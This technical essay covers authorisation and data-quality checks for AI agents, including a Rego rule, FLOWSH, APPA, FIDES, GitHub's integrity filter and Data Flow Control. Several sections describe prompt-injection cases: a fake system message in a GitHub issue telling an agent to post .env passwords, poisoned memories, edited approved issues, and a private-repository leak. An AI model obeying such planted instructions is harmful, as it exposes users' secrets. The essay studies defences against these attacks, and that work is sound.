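Database researchers wrote rules like this before companies had AI agents. In *Query Processing Techniques for Compliance with Data Confidence Policies* (2009), Dai and co-authors describe a confidence policy, which sets the minimum confidence that query results must have before a given subject may use them for a given task. In *Provenance-Based Confidence Policy Management in Data Streams*, Lim, Moon and Bertino write a policy as a role, a purpose and a confidence level. A company might adopt ⟨pricing agent, customer quote, 0.90⟩ and ⟨pricing agent, internal report, 0.70⟩. The agent could then use a price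 with a confidence of 0.80 in an internal report but not in a customer quote.

In the 2009 design, every item in the database has a confidence value, and the database computes the confidence of each query result from its lineage. If a result's confidence is below the level the policy requires, the software searches for the cheapest way to raise it. The paper proposes several algorithms for this search and reports that they were efficient in experiments.

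An example shows why the search needs an algorithm. The quote for a customer abroad depends on three facts, and adding up their error rates guarantees a confidence of only 0.65, while the policy requires 0.85. Suppose the company can pay to check each fact again:

| Fact | Cost of the check | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Exchange rate | $1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
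| Discount | $5.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

No single check is enough. The cheapest combination that passes is checking the discount and the price, which costs $5.50 and guarantees 0.87. A program that always chose the check with the largest gain per dollar would check the exchange rate, then the price, then the discount, and spend $6.50. Software can easily try all eight combinations of three checks, but there are over a million with twenty.

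A more expensive combination can be better than the cheapest one that passes. For another 50 cents per quote, the company could check the exchange rate instead of the price and raise the guarantee to 0.92. If the guarantees are close to the true probabilities, this prevents five more wrong quotes in every hundred, which saves money if a wrong quote costs more than $10.

In Lim and colleagues' system for sensor data, each query has a lower and an upper limit on confidence, and the system removes results outside those limits before returning the rest. Their example is a battlefield network, where critical applications may use only high-confidence readings, while people looking for faulty or sabotaged sensors want the low-confidence ones. This filtering is safe when an agent looks up one price but risky when it adds up rows. If the filter silently removes 50 of 1,000 unpaid invoices, the agent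 will report a total that is too low. The software should return the number of withheld rows along with the results.

A rule can also accept a specific check in place of a high score. Lim, Dai and Bertino's *A Policy-based Approach for Assuring Data Integrity in DBMSs* describes a fictitious financial company whose analysts may read a collected item only if its confidence is at least c or it has passed a verification procedure. This alternative is sensible because a weak source is sometimes right.

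As printed, that rule reads a field called `verified`, which starts as false, but the procedure writes its result to one called `validated`. The rule would therefore refuse every low-confidence item, including those that had passed. The mistake doesn't let failed items through, because the rule requires a positive result. If the rule had refused only items marked as failed, the same mistake would have let all of them through.

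### A sample rule with four outcomes

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine, with its own language, Rego. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, returns only "allow" or "deny", so a company using it would have to produce any other outcome with extra policies or code. A Rego rule can return any value. This illustrative rule for the pricing agent returns one of four:

```rego
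package quotes

default decision := "deny"

decision := "use_another_source" if {
    may_quote
    not data_fit
    input.fallback_available == true
} else := "ask_person" if {
    may_quote
    not may_act_alone
} else := "allow" if {
    may_quote
}

may_quote if {
    input.agent.role == "pricing-agent"
    input.action.name == "send_quote"
    input.user.may_quote == true
    input.recipient.may_see_all_inputs == true
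}

data_fit if {
    input.price.age_hours >= 0
    input.price.age_hours <= 24
    input.price.priceAboveZero == "pass"
    input.price.currencyAllowed == "pass"
    input.price.open_incidents == 0
}

may_act_alone if {
    data_fit
    input.session.integrity == "trusted"
    input.action.reversibility in {"reversible", "reversible_at_cost"}
}
```

All the conditions inside a pair of braces must hold. OPA tries the outcomes in order and returns "deny" if none applies:

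| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The price is 8 hours old, every check has passed and the session is trusted | Allow |
| The price is 32 hours old and the software can reach the live pricing system | Use another source |
| The price is 32 hours old and the live system is down | Ask a person |
| The price is fine, but the model has read a customer's email | Ask a person |
| A marketing agent tries to send a quote | Deny |

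If the price is old and the session is untrusted, the software fetches a new price before it asks a reviewer, who then doesn't have to judge the old one.

Missing information never leads to "allow". A price without an age fails `data_fit`, which sends the software to another source or to a person. The rule also lists the reversibility classes it accepts instead of excluding "irreversible", because a tool with the misspelled label "irreversable" would get past an exclusion. The check for a negative age catches a load time in the future, which usually means a clock is wrong.

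The surrounding software has to set `fallback_available` from a list of approved sources and change it to false once none are left to try. Otherwise the agent could loop forever between two stale tables. The agent also shouldn't choose the source itself, since an attacker can put today's date on a web page to make it look fresh.

### Trusted inputs and trust floors

The condition on `session.integrity` comes from research on information flow. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes an integrity rule that allows an action only if trusted inputs alone led the model to choose it. Everything in the model's context must be trusted, and so must every argument that matters to the action. A matching rule for secrecy lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. In the sample, `may_see_all_inputs` covers this second rule.

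FLOWSH applies these rules to a shell, the text interface through which many agents run commands, and requires approval only when a command breaks one. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. FLOWSH produced 5.8 times fewer approval requests per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. However, the agent's completion rate with FLOWSH was 7.9 percentage points lower on office work and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

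*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) generalises the integrity condition. Each tool has a contract that states the label its results will carry and the requirements for running it. One requirement is a trust floor, the lowest trust level the session may have. A company could define several levels, so that an internal search has no floor, drafting a quote needs "internal", and making a payment needs "verified". The contract can also set conditions on past events, such as that a manager has approved a refund or that nobody has already paid it.

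APPA compares the floor with the label that the session would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. For example, one of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. The session is clean before the call, so checking its existing label would let the email go. After a tool runs, APPA also checks the actual result before the model sees it, in case it differs from the contract.

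If a tool has no label, APPA records its result as unknown and lets the agent carry on. When a later tool has a requirement that depends on the missing label, a procedure registered by the company must establish a label no higher than a preset maximum, or the call fails. APPA thus waits to settle the label until a call depends on it, instead of treating all unlabelled data as untrusted from the start.

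Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a session falls below a trust floor, further reading can never bring it back up, because a session takes the lowest label of any data it has read. The sample rule therefore tries another source when a price is old, but not when the session is untrusted. After a refusal, APPA instead offers the agent the remedies that the company has registered. A person or another authority can approve that exact call, or a registered program can clean the data. Approval does not change the session's label, so a manager's approval of one quote does not cover the next.

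The agent can also avoid the problem by reading risky material in a separate branch of the session. The company can limit that branch to certain types of answer, as FIDES does with its isolated model. For example, a branch that reads a public page about a fault may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component. The company has to decide explicitly whether to treat those answers as trusted.

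The researchers tested APPA with three language models. Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office tasks, gave these results:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| Permissive controls | 90.0–92.5% | 30.0–39.5% |
| FIDES, as the researchers configured it | 36–46% | 26–35% |
| APPA without branches (one model) | 56.5% | 0% |
| APPA without suggested remedies (one model) | 35.0% | 0% |

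Removing the remedies, which tell an agent what would make a refused action acceptable, prevented agents from completing far more work than the security checks did. An agent that learns only that its call has failed often can't finish the task, so a policy engine should return remedies along with its decision. The comparison with FIDES is less informative because the FIDES policies omitted several constraints that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps.

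APPA again stopped every attack on AgentThreatBench, whose 24 tasks include poisoned memories, but it completed only 64–77% of tasks. In the memory tasks with ordinary prompts, APPA completed 71 of 150, while one FIDES configuration completed all 150. That configuration did not check what passed from memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against it when the prompts encouraged the model to follow planted instructions.

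None of the 1,320 attack episodes against APPA succeeded. They came from only 44 task designs, repeated with different models and prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 separate attacks would be. The researchers left out AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test SPA and Kairos, because the latest models resist its planted instructions without any defence. None of the tests involved stale or incomplete data.

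### Deriving the threshold

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran suggest that an agent act alone when confidence is at least 85%, or 90% for pricing and 70% for an internal FAQ. They present these thresholds as examples to adjust, and a company can derive its own from its costs.

Let p be the probability that the data is right, L the loss from acting on wrong data, and c the cost of a review. Acting without a review has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. A review costs c every time and, if the reviewer catches every error, nothing more. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)L < c, or:

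`p > 1 − c/L`

With a review cost of $6, the thresholds are:

| Loss if the data is wrong | Act without review if p is above |
|---|---|
| $20 | 0.70 |
| $60 | 0.90 |
| $6,000 | 0.999 |

If the loss from a mistake is smaller than the cost of a review, the threshold is negative and the agent should never ask for one. The formula can also be used to work out the loss that a threshold implies. A company that sets a threshold of 85% and pays $6 for a review is in effect assuming that a mistake costs $40.

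One threshold per agent is too coarse. Quoting the old price of Product X loses $10 on an order of one unit and $5,000 on an order of 500, so the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.9988, even if the agent, price and customer are the same. The policy engine therefore needs the order size as well as the age of the price.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The falling attention is a reason to doubt the assumption, though the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. If reviewers catch a share r of the errors, the threshold becomes `1 − c/(rL)`. With L at $60 and r at one half, it falls from 0.90 to 0.80. A review that misses half the errors is worth half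 as much, so the company should request fewer reviews. Improving the review would usually be better, for instance by showing the age of the price and the live figure side by side.

At night there may be nobody to ask, so the company has to compare sending the quote with sending nothing. If a correct quote earns a profit g, sending is better when `p > L/(L + g)`. With a loss of $60 and a profit of $20, the threshold is 0.75.

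The third row of the table is hard to apply in practice, because a company would have to check about 3,000 quotes and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. When the possible loss is large, the company will rarely have enough evidence to justify acting without a review, whatever the score.

### Calibrating the score

The p in the formula is a probability, so a data quality score cannot stand in for it until someone has calibrated the score. A table that passes 92% of its checks does not necessarily give a right answer 92% of the time. If half the checks test for blank product descriptions, the score may have almost nothing to do with whether the price is correct.

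A company could calibrate its score as follows:

1. Record the score of every proposed quote before anyone reviews it.
2. Draw a random sample from each range of scores. Include quotes that the agent sent alone, since a sample of referred quotes would contain only the doubtful ones.
3. Find out whether each sampled quote was right, using a source other than the one the agent used.
4. Work out the share of right quotes in each range, and use that share as p.
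5. Test the result on later quotes, and repeat the exercise when the pipeline or the model changes.

Suppose the sample gives these results:

| Score | Quotes checked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 300 | 258 | 86% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 200 | 150 | 75% |

For a quote with a possible loss of $60, the threshold is 0.90. A quote with a score of 0.92 appears to pass, but quotes in that score range are right only 86% of the time. Sending it without a review has an expected cost of $8.40, $2.40 more than the cost of a review. The agent should act alone only if the score is at least 0.95.

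The shares are uncertain. With 300 quotes, a result of 86% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 82% to 90%. Using the lower end is safer for costly actions. If a higher score range does worse than a lower one, the company probably needs a larger sample or a smoothing method that keeps p from falling as the score rises.

Calibration describes the period the sample came from. Quotes that are right 93% of the time over a year may be almost always wrong on the morning after the price feed fails. An attacker can also study which documents get high scores and write one that will score high. A calibrated p is therefore useful for ordinary errors but can't replace the condition on integrity or the limit on age.

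Once the company has a calibrated figure, it can add one line to `may_act_alone`:

```rego
input.quote.p >= 1 - (input.review_cost / input.loss_if_wrong)
```

### Hard gates and weighted scores

The sample rule uses hard gates for data quality, so one failed condition prevents the agent from acting alone on that data. A company could instead weight each signal, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran call the design of such a score an open problem. They advise starting with a gate that refers every breach of a data contract to a person, and adding a weighted score only after showing that it does better than the gate.

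Arithmetic supports their advice. Suppose the price is three days old, so freshness scores 0, while completeness, consistency and the model's own confidence each score 1. If freshness has a weight of 0.10 and the other three have 0.30 each, the total is 0.90, which passes a threshold of 0.85. Freshness would need a weight above 0.15 to stop the quote by itself. Since the weights add up to 1, at most six signals can have a weight that large. If a company has seven conditions that should each be able to stop an action, no choice of weights will work at that threshold.

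Sadalage and Chandrasekaran say that a breach of the freshness limit should push the score below the threshold, however high the model's confidence. A score that always does this works as a pass/fail gate, and a gate is easier than a score to explain to whoever has to approve the quote.

Gates have drawbacks too. Under a 24-hour limit, a price that is five minutes too old fails outright, though it is hardly riskier than one five minutes within the limit. Each extra gate also adds false alarms. A score can allow for small breaches, and a company can test whether that helps by running both methods on the same quotes.

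Suppose the gate refers 50 of 1,000 quotes for review and lets two bad ones through, while the score refers 30 and lets five through. If each review costs $6 and each bad quote loses $60, the gate costs $420 and the score $480. If each bad quote loses only $20, the gate costs $340 and the score $280. The better method depends on the action, so a company might reasonably use a score for internal reports and keep the gate for quotes.

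### Reversibility before amount

Many companies use the amount of money involved to decide what an agent may do alone. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran prefer to rank actions as cleanly reversible, reversible at a cost, or irreversible, and would require a person's approval for every irreversible action. In their example, a $50,000 correction to an internal ledger is safer to automate than a $200 payment to an outside account, because the company can reverse the correction but may never recover the payment.

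The threshold formula is consistent with them, because L is what the company loses after repairing the damage. If undoing the ledger entry takes $30 of an accountant's time, L is $30 and the threshold is 0.80. If the $200 payment is unrecoverable, the threshold is 0.97. A limit of $1,000 would have allowed the payment and blocked the correction.

The amount still matters when an action is irreversible. A $200,000 payment needs much more care than a $200 one. Requiring approval for every irreversible action can go too far, because a sent email is irreversible too. A support agent that writes 1,000 emails a day would need 1,000 approvals, and its reviewers would soon stop reading the emails. When the worst outcome of an irreversible action is a small loss, the threshold is probably a better guide than a blanket rule.

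Reversibility also changes with time. The company can withdraw a quote until the customer accepts it, and can easily correct a ledger entry until it publishes its accounts. The policy engine should therefore check an action's reversibility class when the agent acts, instead of storing one permanent label for each tool. A reversible action is also less safe if nobody checks it while the company can still undo a mistake.

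Software can sometimes make an action reversible. FLOWSH keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer until they pass the policy or a person approves them, and otherwise discards them. It can't recall a network request, so it blocks a doubtful one before it leaves. A company could similarly hold outgoing quotes for ten minutes and cancel any that used an old price if a new one loads in that time.

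### Text that informs but never authorises

Most business rules are written as prose in refund policies, contracts and manuals. If an agent reads the refund policy and decides for itself whether a refund is permitted, anyone who can alter that text, or add a false version to the search index, can influence the decision. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran therefore propose that retrieved text may inform an action but never authorise it.

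In this design, people extract the rules from the documents beforehand and store them as preconditions of the action. A refund requires that an original payment exists, that it has not already been refunded, and that the user the agent acts for may authorise the amount. When the agent proposes a refund, ordinary software checks these conditions against the live records. The agent may still read the customer's complaint to decide what to propose, and a person may read it as evidence. If no written rule covers the case, the agent must refer it to a person rather than interpret the policy itself.

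A poisoned document then can't give the agent a permission it lacked. As Sadalage and Chandrasekaran acknowledge, it can still affect what the agent proposes, and fabricated evidence may persuade a reviewer. The design also delays policy changes. If the company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, the stored rule still allows 60 until somebody changes it. Each rule therefore links to the passage it came from, and a change to the document queues the rule for review. Software can detect that the text has changed, but a person has to judge whether the rule should change too. The company could require approval for costly actions until the review is finished.

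A verified trust signal can affect permission without breaking this principle, even though it arrives with the data, because no model has to decide whether to believe it. A model could believe a retrieved product description that contains the sentence "finance confirmed this price today". The `loadedAt` field, by contrast, has a fixed meaning and comes from an issuer that the company has approved for that statement. Software only compares it with a limit that a person wrote beforehand. An attacker who controls the product description can't change any of this.

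The signal must also be unable to create a right. In the sample rule, an agent that fails `may_quote` cannot quote a price, however fresh the price is. Even a forged load time could only restore a permission the agent would have had with good data.

The distinction no longer holds if a model produces the signal by reading the text, because planted text can then influence the rating. Such ratings should only make a rule stricter, for example by sending a suspicious document to a person. APPA does allow a company to use a second model as an approver, within limits fixed in advance on what it may approve. Those limits restrict the damage from a bad judgement, but the model can still make one.

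### Whether data quality belongs in authorisation

Some security engineers would object to putting `data_fit` in this rule. They would argue that authorisation concerns rights, and an agent doesn't lose its right to send quotes because a price feed has failed. If the rule also checks data quality, an administrator who sees repeated refusals may conclude that the agent has too few permissions and widen its role, when the real fault is a stalled job. Security teams also rarely know how old a price can safely be. On this view, quality checks belong in the action's preconditions, inside the system that sends the quotes, where they would protect human users as well.

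Lim and colleagues' database paper and Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's design both make this distinction. The database policies are meant to stop improper access by people who already have the necessary privileges, while existing controls handle unauthorised access. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran list permissions and preconditions as separate parts of an action's definition.

The objection is right about the concepts but doesn't settle where the software should evaluate them. A quoting system can check the current price by itself, but it relies on the agent's software to pass on that the agent read a stranger's email three steps earlier, or that a sales forecast came from a table with an open incident. Some check has to combine the requested action with the history of the data. The policy engine could do this, since it already receives the request and evaluates conditions other than rights, such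 as the time of day.

It is probably best to keep rights and fitness in separate rules and evaluate them together, as the sample does with `may_quote` and `data_fit`. The security team would own the rule on rights and the pricing team the rule on data. The engine should return a reason with each decision, such as "price is 32 hours old", so that the alert goes to the team that can repair the feed and nobody responds to a refusal by giving the agent a wider role. Where a live record exists and the action depends on nothing else, it is simpler to make the check a precondition in the quoting system and leave it out of the policy engine.

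## Deciding where the check runs

The pricing agent's sample rule runs just before the agent sends a quote. A company can also check data before it enters the store that the agent reads, when the agent reads it, or inside the database while a query runs. An early check protects everyone who uses the data, but a later one can take account of what the agent is about to do.

### Before storage: quarantine

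Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend a quarantine pattern, in which a validation gate sits between the source systems and the agent's store. The gate tests whether incoming data matches the schema (the expected columns and types), is recent enough and meets the quality rules. Data that passes all three tests moves into the certified tier. Anything else goes to a dead-letter queue for a person to review, and the gate sends an alert.

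For the price table, the gate would catch the price of −5.00 and the price in yen before any agent, dashboard or analyst used them. It runs once per load, however many quotes the agent sends that day.

The gate is less effective at catching old data, because it runs when data arrives and a broken feed delivers nothing. If the feed breaks after Monday's prices pass, those prices will still be in the store on Thursday unless something tests them again. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran want any price loaded more than 24 hours ago to be quarantined, so the company also needs a scheduled job that re-tests stored data. If that job runs every hour, an agent can still use a price that is almost 25 hours old.

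Rejecting a single row can also leave an old price in use. Suppose Tuesday's load has a price of −5.00 for Product X, and the gate holds back that row and loads the other 999. Monday's price for Product X may then stay in the store, and the agent will quote it. The gate has to remove or mark the old row too, so the agent can reply that it has no current price.

Rejecting the whole load avoids this problem but stops every quote because of one bad row. A reasonable compromise is to reject only the failing rows up to a limit, perhaps 1% of the load, and to reject the whole load if more fail. If 300 of 1,000 rows fail, the fault probably affects some of the other 700 as well.

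Most of the ongoing work is reviewing rejected rows. If the gate rejects 20 rows a day and each takes five minutes to sort out, somebody spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on the queue. Rows that nobody reviews stay out of the agent's price list, so without a reviewer the list gets shorter every day.

A gate can't catch a wrong price that looks normal, and it doesn't check a customer's email that goes straight to the agent. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran present quarantine as a design pattern and give no results from a company that uses it.

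### When the agent reads: GitHub's integrity filter

GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature runs coding agents in software repositories, where they sort issues (posts that report faults), investigate failed builds and update documentation. Almost anyone can post an issue on a public repository, so an agent that reads issues also reads text from strangers. GitHub's integrity filter removes content below a chosen level of trust before the model receives it. GitHub (2026) listed the filter among the feature's safeguards when the public preview began on 11 June, and InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reported the general release in November.

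In spring 2026 the filter had five levels, from most to least trusted:

| Level | Content at this level |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Accepted pull requests and everything in the project's main version, whoever wrote it |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members, collaborators, trusted bots and listed users; pull requests on public repositories that don't come from a separate copy of the project; everything in private repositories |
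| `unapproved` | Content from past and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including content from people with no link to the project |
| `blocked` | Content from users on a block list |

A team can set any of the first four as the minimum. The gateway always removes blocked content, even if the minimum is `none`.

If the team sets no minimum, public repositories default to `approved` and private ones have no filter. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March, these defaults date from version 0.60.0 that month. Setting the minimum to `approved` on a private repository would change little, since everything there already counts as approved. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the agent will treat the email as trusted.

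The filter runs in a gateway between the agent and GitHub and has two components. A guard, which contains the rules about GitHub, works out the level of each item in a result and writes it as a set of tags, such as `approved:myorg/web-app`. A monitor then checks whether those tags include all the tags the agent requires. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group, explains that the monitor treats tags as plain strings with no meaning. To cover another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, developers would write a new guard and keep the same monitor.

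This split makes the monitor small enough to review thoroughly, but its decisions depend on accurate tags. If a guard tags a stranger's comment as a member's, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and let the comment through. The design would work less well for freshness, because a tag such as `under-24-hours` can become wrong while the agent is still working.

### An outsider's issue, from removal to approval

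Teams can raise or lower the level of particular items. The gateway starts with the level from the table and applies the first of these rules that matches:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item becomes `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, it becomes `none`.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the item becomes at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, it becomes at least `approved`.
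5. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

Suppose a public project uses the default minimum and has chosen `safe-for-agent` as an approval label. A person with no link to the project posts an issue about a failed build:

1. The agent asks for the open issues, and GitHub returns 12, including the new one.
2. The guard gives the new issue the level `none`. The author is on neither list and the issue has no label, so the level stays the same.
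3. The monitor finds that `none` is below `approved`. The gateway removes the issue and passes the other 11 to the agent.
4. The gateway logs the tool, the author, the tags and the reason for the removal.
5. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the issue and adds the label `safe-for-agent`.
6. On the next run, the guard again starts at `none`, but the approval label raises the issue to `approved` and the agent receives it.

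If a colleague later adds a refusal label such as `needs-security-review`, the issue drops back to `none` even though it still has the approval label.

The approval label applies to the issue, not to particular wording. Authors can normally edit their own issues, so an outsider could wait for a maintainer to approve a harmless report and then add an instruction to it. A team should check how its workflow handles edited issues before relying on these labels.

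GitHub also offers an optional setting that lets maintainers approve or reject an item with an emoji reaction, which is useful for single comments. GitHub Next says that a thumbs-down overrides a trusted author, an approval label and a thumbs-up, and that only the block list overrides a thumbs-down. Its description doesn't mention refusal labels, and the ordered rules in the reference documentation don't include reactions, so a team that uses both should test which one wins when an issue has a refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up.

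### What the filter costs and misses

The agent gets no notice that the gateway has removed anything, so it can't tell a filtered list from a complete one. If someone asks it how many issues are open, it will answer 11. People can find the missing issue in the log.

Maintainers also have to read whatever the filter hides from the agent. If outsiders file 40 issues a day and each takes two minutes to check, that adds 80 minutes of work a day, which a lower minimum level would reduce. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for sorting community issues, and `none` for detecting spam, provided that someone reviews the agent's output before applying it. GitHub Next suggests `merged` for agents that review code, but a pull request waiting for review is not yet merged, so the filter would hide it from an agent that fetches it through the gateway. `approved` seems more practical for that job.

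Content can also reach the agent through setup steps, which many workflows run before the agent starts. A proxy filters what those steps fetch from GitHub, but it applies only the minimum level and ignores the block list, the trusted list and both kinds of label. If a setup step saves a member's issue to a file, the agent may read it there even if the issue has a refusal label.

Saved memory was another possible route. GitHub's *Weekly Update* of 30 March 2026 reports that the software now keeps each level's memory in a separate branch of storage and discards older entries because nobody can tell which level they came from. It mentions that a run at the `unapproved` level can't read what a `merged` run wrote. Separate branches should also prevent a trusted run from picking up notes that an agent wrote after reading strangers' text, which matters more for security.

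GitHub Next acknowledges two larger limits. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker posts from it counts as approved. The software also tracks which data came from private repositories but does not yet stop an agent from publishing it. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs showed that an issue in a public repository could make a workflow publish a private repository's README file, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). It is unclear whether that workflow used integrity filtering.

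The levels also give no information about quality, so an outdated page of merged instructions still has the highest level.

### When the agent acts: Microsoft's FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES feature, which builds on Costa and colleagues' planner, checks tool calls. It can also hide untrusted text from the main model, and does so by default, but the check works without this. Developers can set two limits on a tool:

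- `accepts_untrusted: False` stops the tool if the agent has read anything untrusted during the run.
- `max_allowed_confidentiality` stops the tool if the agent has read anything more secret than the stated level. The levels are `public`, `private` and `user_identity`.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues. An attacker posts a plausible bug report that ends with a fake system message. The message tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and to post the contents as a reply. With hiding switched off, the check works like this:

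1. The agent reads the issue, and the run becomes untrusted.
2. The model follows the planted instruction and reads `.env`. The framework permits this, but the run now also counts as private.
3. The model tries to post a comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework stops the call before it runs.

If the message had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, `accepts_untrusted: False` on the file-writing tool would have stopped it.

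The passwords stay off the public page, but the model has already read them, and they may also be in the model provider's logs. To prevent this, a company needs ordinary read permissions that stop the agent from reading the file.

The comment tool in the example also has a limit on secrecy but no explicit limit on integrity. If the attacker asked the agent to post a link to a fake fix, the comment would contain nothing private and would pass the secrecy limit. The announcement's introduction describes the framework as blocking comments while any untrusted content is in scope, but the later walkthrough relies only on the secrecy limit. Developers should therefore set `accepts_untrusted` explicitly on every tool that can do harm.

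Teams should also set the default for unlabelled tools themselves, because Microsoft's descriptions of it conflict. The output of an unlabelled tool is trusted according to the May announcement but untrusted according to Microsoft's documentation. An upgrade or a copied example could leave a team with the less safe default.

When a call breaks a limit, the framework can block it or ask a person to approve it. If a developer switches on approval, it takes precedence over blocking. A third mode lets every call through and records what the framework would have stopped, so a team can count false alarms before enforcing anything.

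The check adds some processing to every tool call, and hiding untrusted text adds a second model call whenever the agent needs to work with that text. Microsoft also says that the approval request gives the reviewer little detail and that the isolated model can answer only one question at a time. At launch the feature was experimental and worked only in Python.

For the pricing agent, a limit on `send_quote` would prevent a customer's email from triggering a quote unless a person approved it. The agent could still send a quote based on an old price, because FIDES has labels for integrity and secrecy but none for age. A three-day-old price from the company's own table counts as trusted and public, so the company would have to add its own check on when the data was loaded.

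### A commercial product that checks data quality

Bigeye, which sells data-monitoring software, says one of its products does make access depend on quality. The product page, *AI Guardian*, describes rules that customers can write to warn an agent, route it to another source, restrict it, send a case for review or block it. The rules can use data quality, classification, governance status and ownership. Bigeye's *Your agents are only as good as the data they run on* lists three checks on every request: whether a field is sensitive, whether a table is stale and whether someone has approved the dataset.

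*Introducing*, the launch post on Bigeye's blog (Vidal, 2025), describes three modes: monitoring, which records requests; advising, which suggests better data to the agent; and steering, which blocks access. Advice can run inside a customer's data platform, while strict enforcement uses a separate gateway. Because a model can ignore advice, only the gateway can refuse an action the way a policy engine does.

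Bigeye describes these as rules for the moment when an agent acts, but in Vidal's account the product evaluates requests for data. An agent may make the same request for the price table whether it is writing an internal report or a quote for 500 units. To apply different limits, the product would need to receive the agent's purpose with the request.

The product page also describes "guardian agents", AI agents that watch other agents. Planted text can influence a model's judgement, so a buyer should ask which refusals come from fixed rules and which from a model.

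It is unclear how much of this has been available, or since when. Vidal announced a private preview in December 2025. In May 2026, Bigeye's *What is an agent trust platform?* (2026) described access enforcement as still in development and planned for later that year. The undated product page offers a free trial for users of Claude Code and of Snowflake Intelligence, a data assistant.

All of this comes from Bigeye itself. The company gives no figures for how many bad actions the product stops or how many good ones it blocks, and there appears to be no independent test. Gartner, a research firm, lists Bigeye as a representative vendor in its guide to this market, but a listing is not a test. In its May post, Bigeye also argues that rival data-quality and monitoring products find faults without deciding whether an agent's request should go ahead. Bigeye has an interest in that claim, but if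 the claim is right, few companies could buy authorisation based on data quality in mid-2026.

### Inside the database: Data Flow Control

An agent that answers business questions often writes database queries itself. A read permission lets it use a table but does not control how it combines the rows. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes rules about which rows may contribute to a result, and Passant, open-source software that enforces them. Passant sits in front of an ordinary database and rewrites each query before it runs.

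A rule names the source tables, a condition and what to do if a result breaks it. This illustrative rule requires every sales total to come from rows loaded in the past 24 hours:

```
SOURCE Sales
CONSTRAINT min(Sales.loaded_at) >= now() - INTERVAL '24 hours'
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Suppose the agent asks for forecast sales by region:

```sql
SELECT region, sum(forecast) AS total
FROM Sales
GROUP BY region;
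```

Passant would turn this into something like:

```sql
SELECT region, total
FROM (
  SELECT region, sum(forecast) AS total,
         min(loaded_at) AS oldest
  FROM Sales
  GROUP BY region
) AS checked
WHERE oldest >= now() - INTERVAL '24 hours';
```

While the database adds up each region's forecasts, it also finds the oldest load time among the rows it uses. It then removes any region with an old row and leaves the load-time column out of the answer. Earlier systems recorded the full provenance of every result before checking it, which is much slower.

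With `REMOVE`, one old row among 500 removes a whole region from the result. `KILL` cancels the query with an error instead, which is usually safer for totals.

Rules can also control what an agent writes. In Summers's main example, an agent fills in a table of business expenses from a user's receipts. One rule requires every expense to come from a real receipt with the same identifier, so the agent can't invent a purchase. Another limits the deduction for a meal to 50%. A company could similarly require each row in a quotes table to copy its product and amount from the price table. If the model typed $49.99 from memory, the database would reject the quote because no row of the price table contributed to it.

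Summers tested Passant with TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, on five database systems: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. The main results were:

- On DuckDB, the best rewriting method added less than 10% to the running time of every query except one. That query tests whether a matching row exists, and Passant has to replace the test with a slower join.
- Averaged over the queries, the overhead was about zero on all five systems.
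- Methods that recorded provenance first slowed some queries by 300–700% and others by 2,000–75,000%.
- A million rules made from one template took no longer than a single rule, because Passant can keep the strictest limit and drop the rest.

These results are strong evidence that this kind of check can add little overhead, but the rule in the main tests was simple and never removed a row. Summers expects rules that remove rows to add less overhead, but complicated conditions could add more. In a separate test with 1,000 updates, about 30% of which broke a rule, Passant and the language model GPT-5.2 both judged every update correctly, and Passant was about 100 times faster.

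The biggest limit for agents is that Passant checks one query at a time. If the agent reads a price in one query and writes a quote in another, Passant does not connect them. Developers can work around this by giving the agent a tool that copies the price and writes the quote in a single query, but not when the agent sends the quote by email. Passant also doesn't yet cover recursive queries, running totals or queries about missing rows, such as a list of customers with no unpaid invoices.

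Someone has to test the conditions of any written rule. Summers offers a version of the meal rule that uses a language model to check whether a receipt is for a meal. As printed, the rule allows a deduction above 50% only if the answer is yes, so it would allow a full deduction for a steak dinner and refuse one for a laptop.

### Which faults each check can catch

| Fault | Quarantine | GitHub's filter | FIDES | Data Flow Control |
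|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price of −5.00 | Stops it on arrival | No check | No check | Can keep it out of results |
| A price loaded three days ago | Stops it only if a job re-tests the store | No check | No check | Can stop it if each row has a load time |
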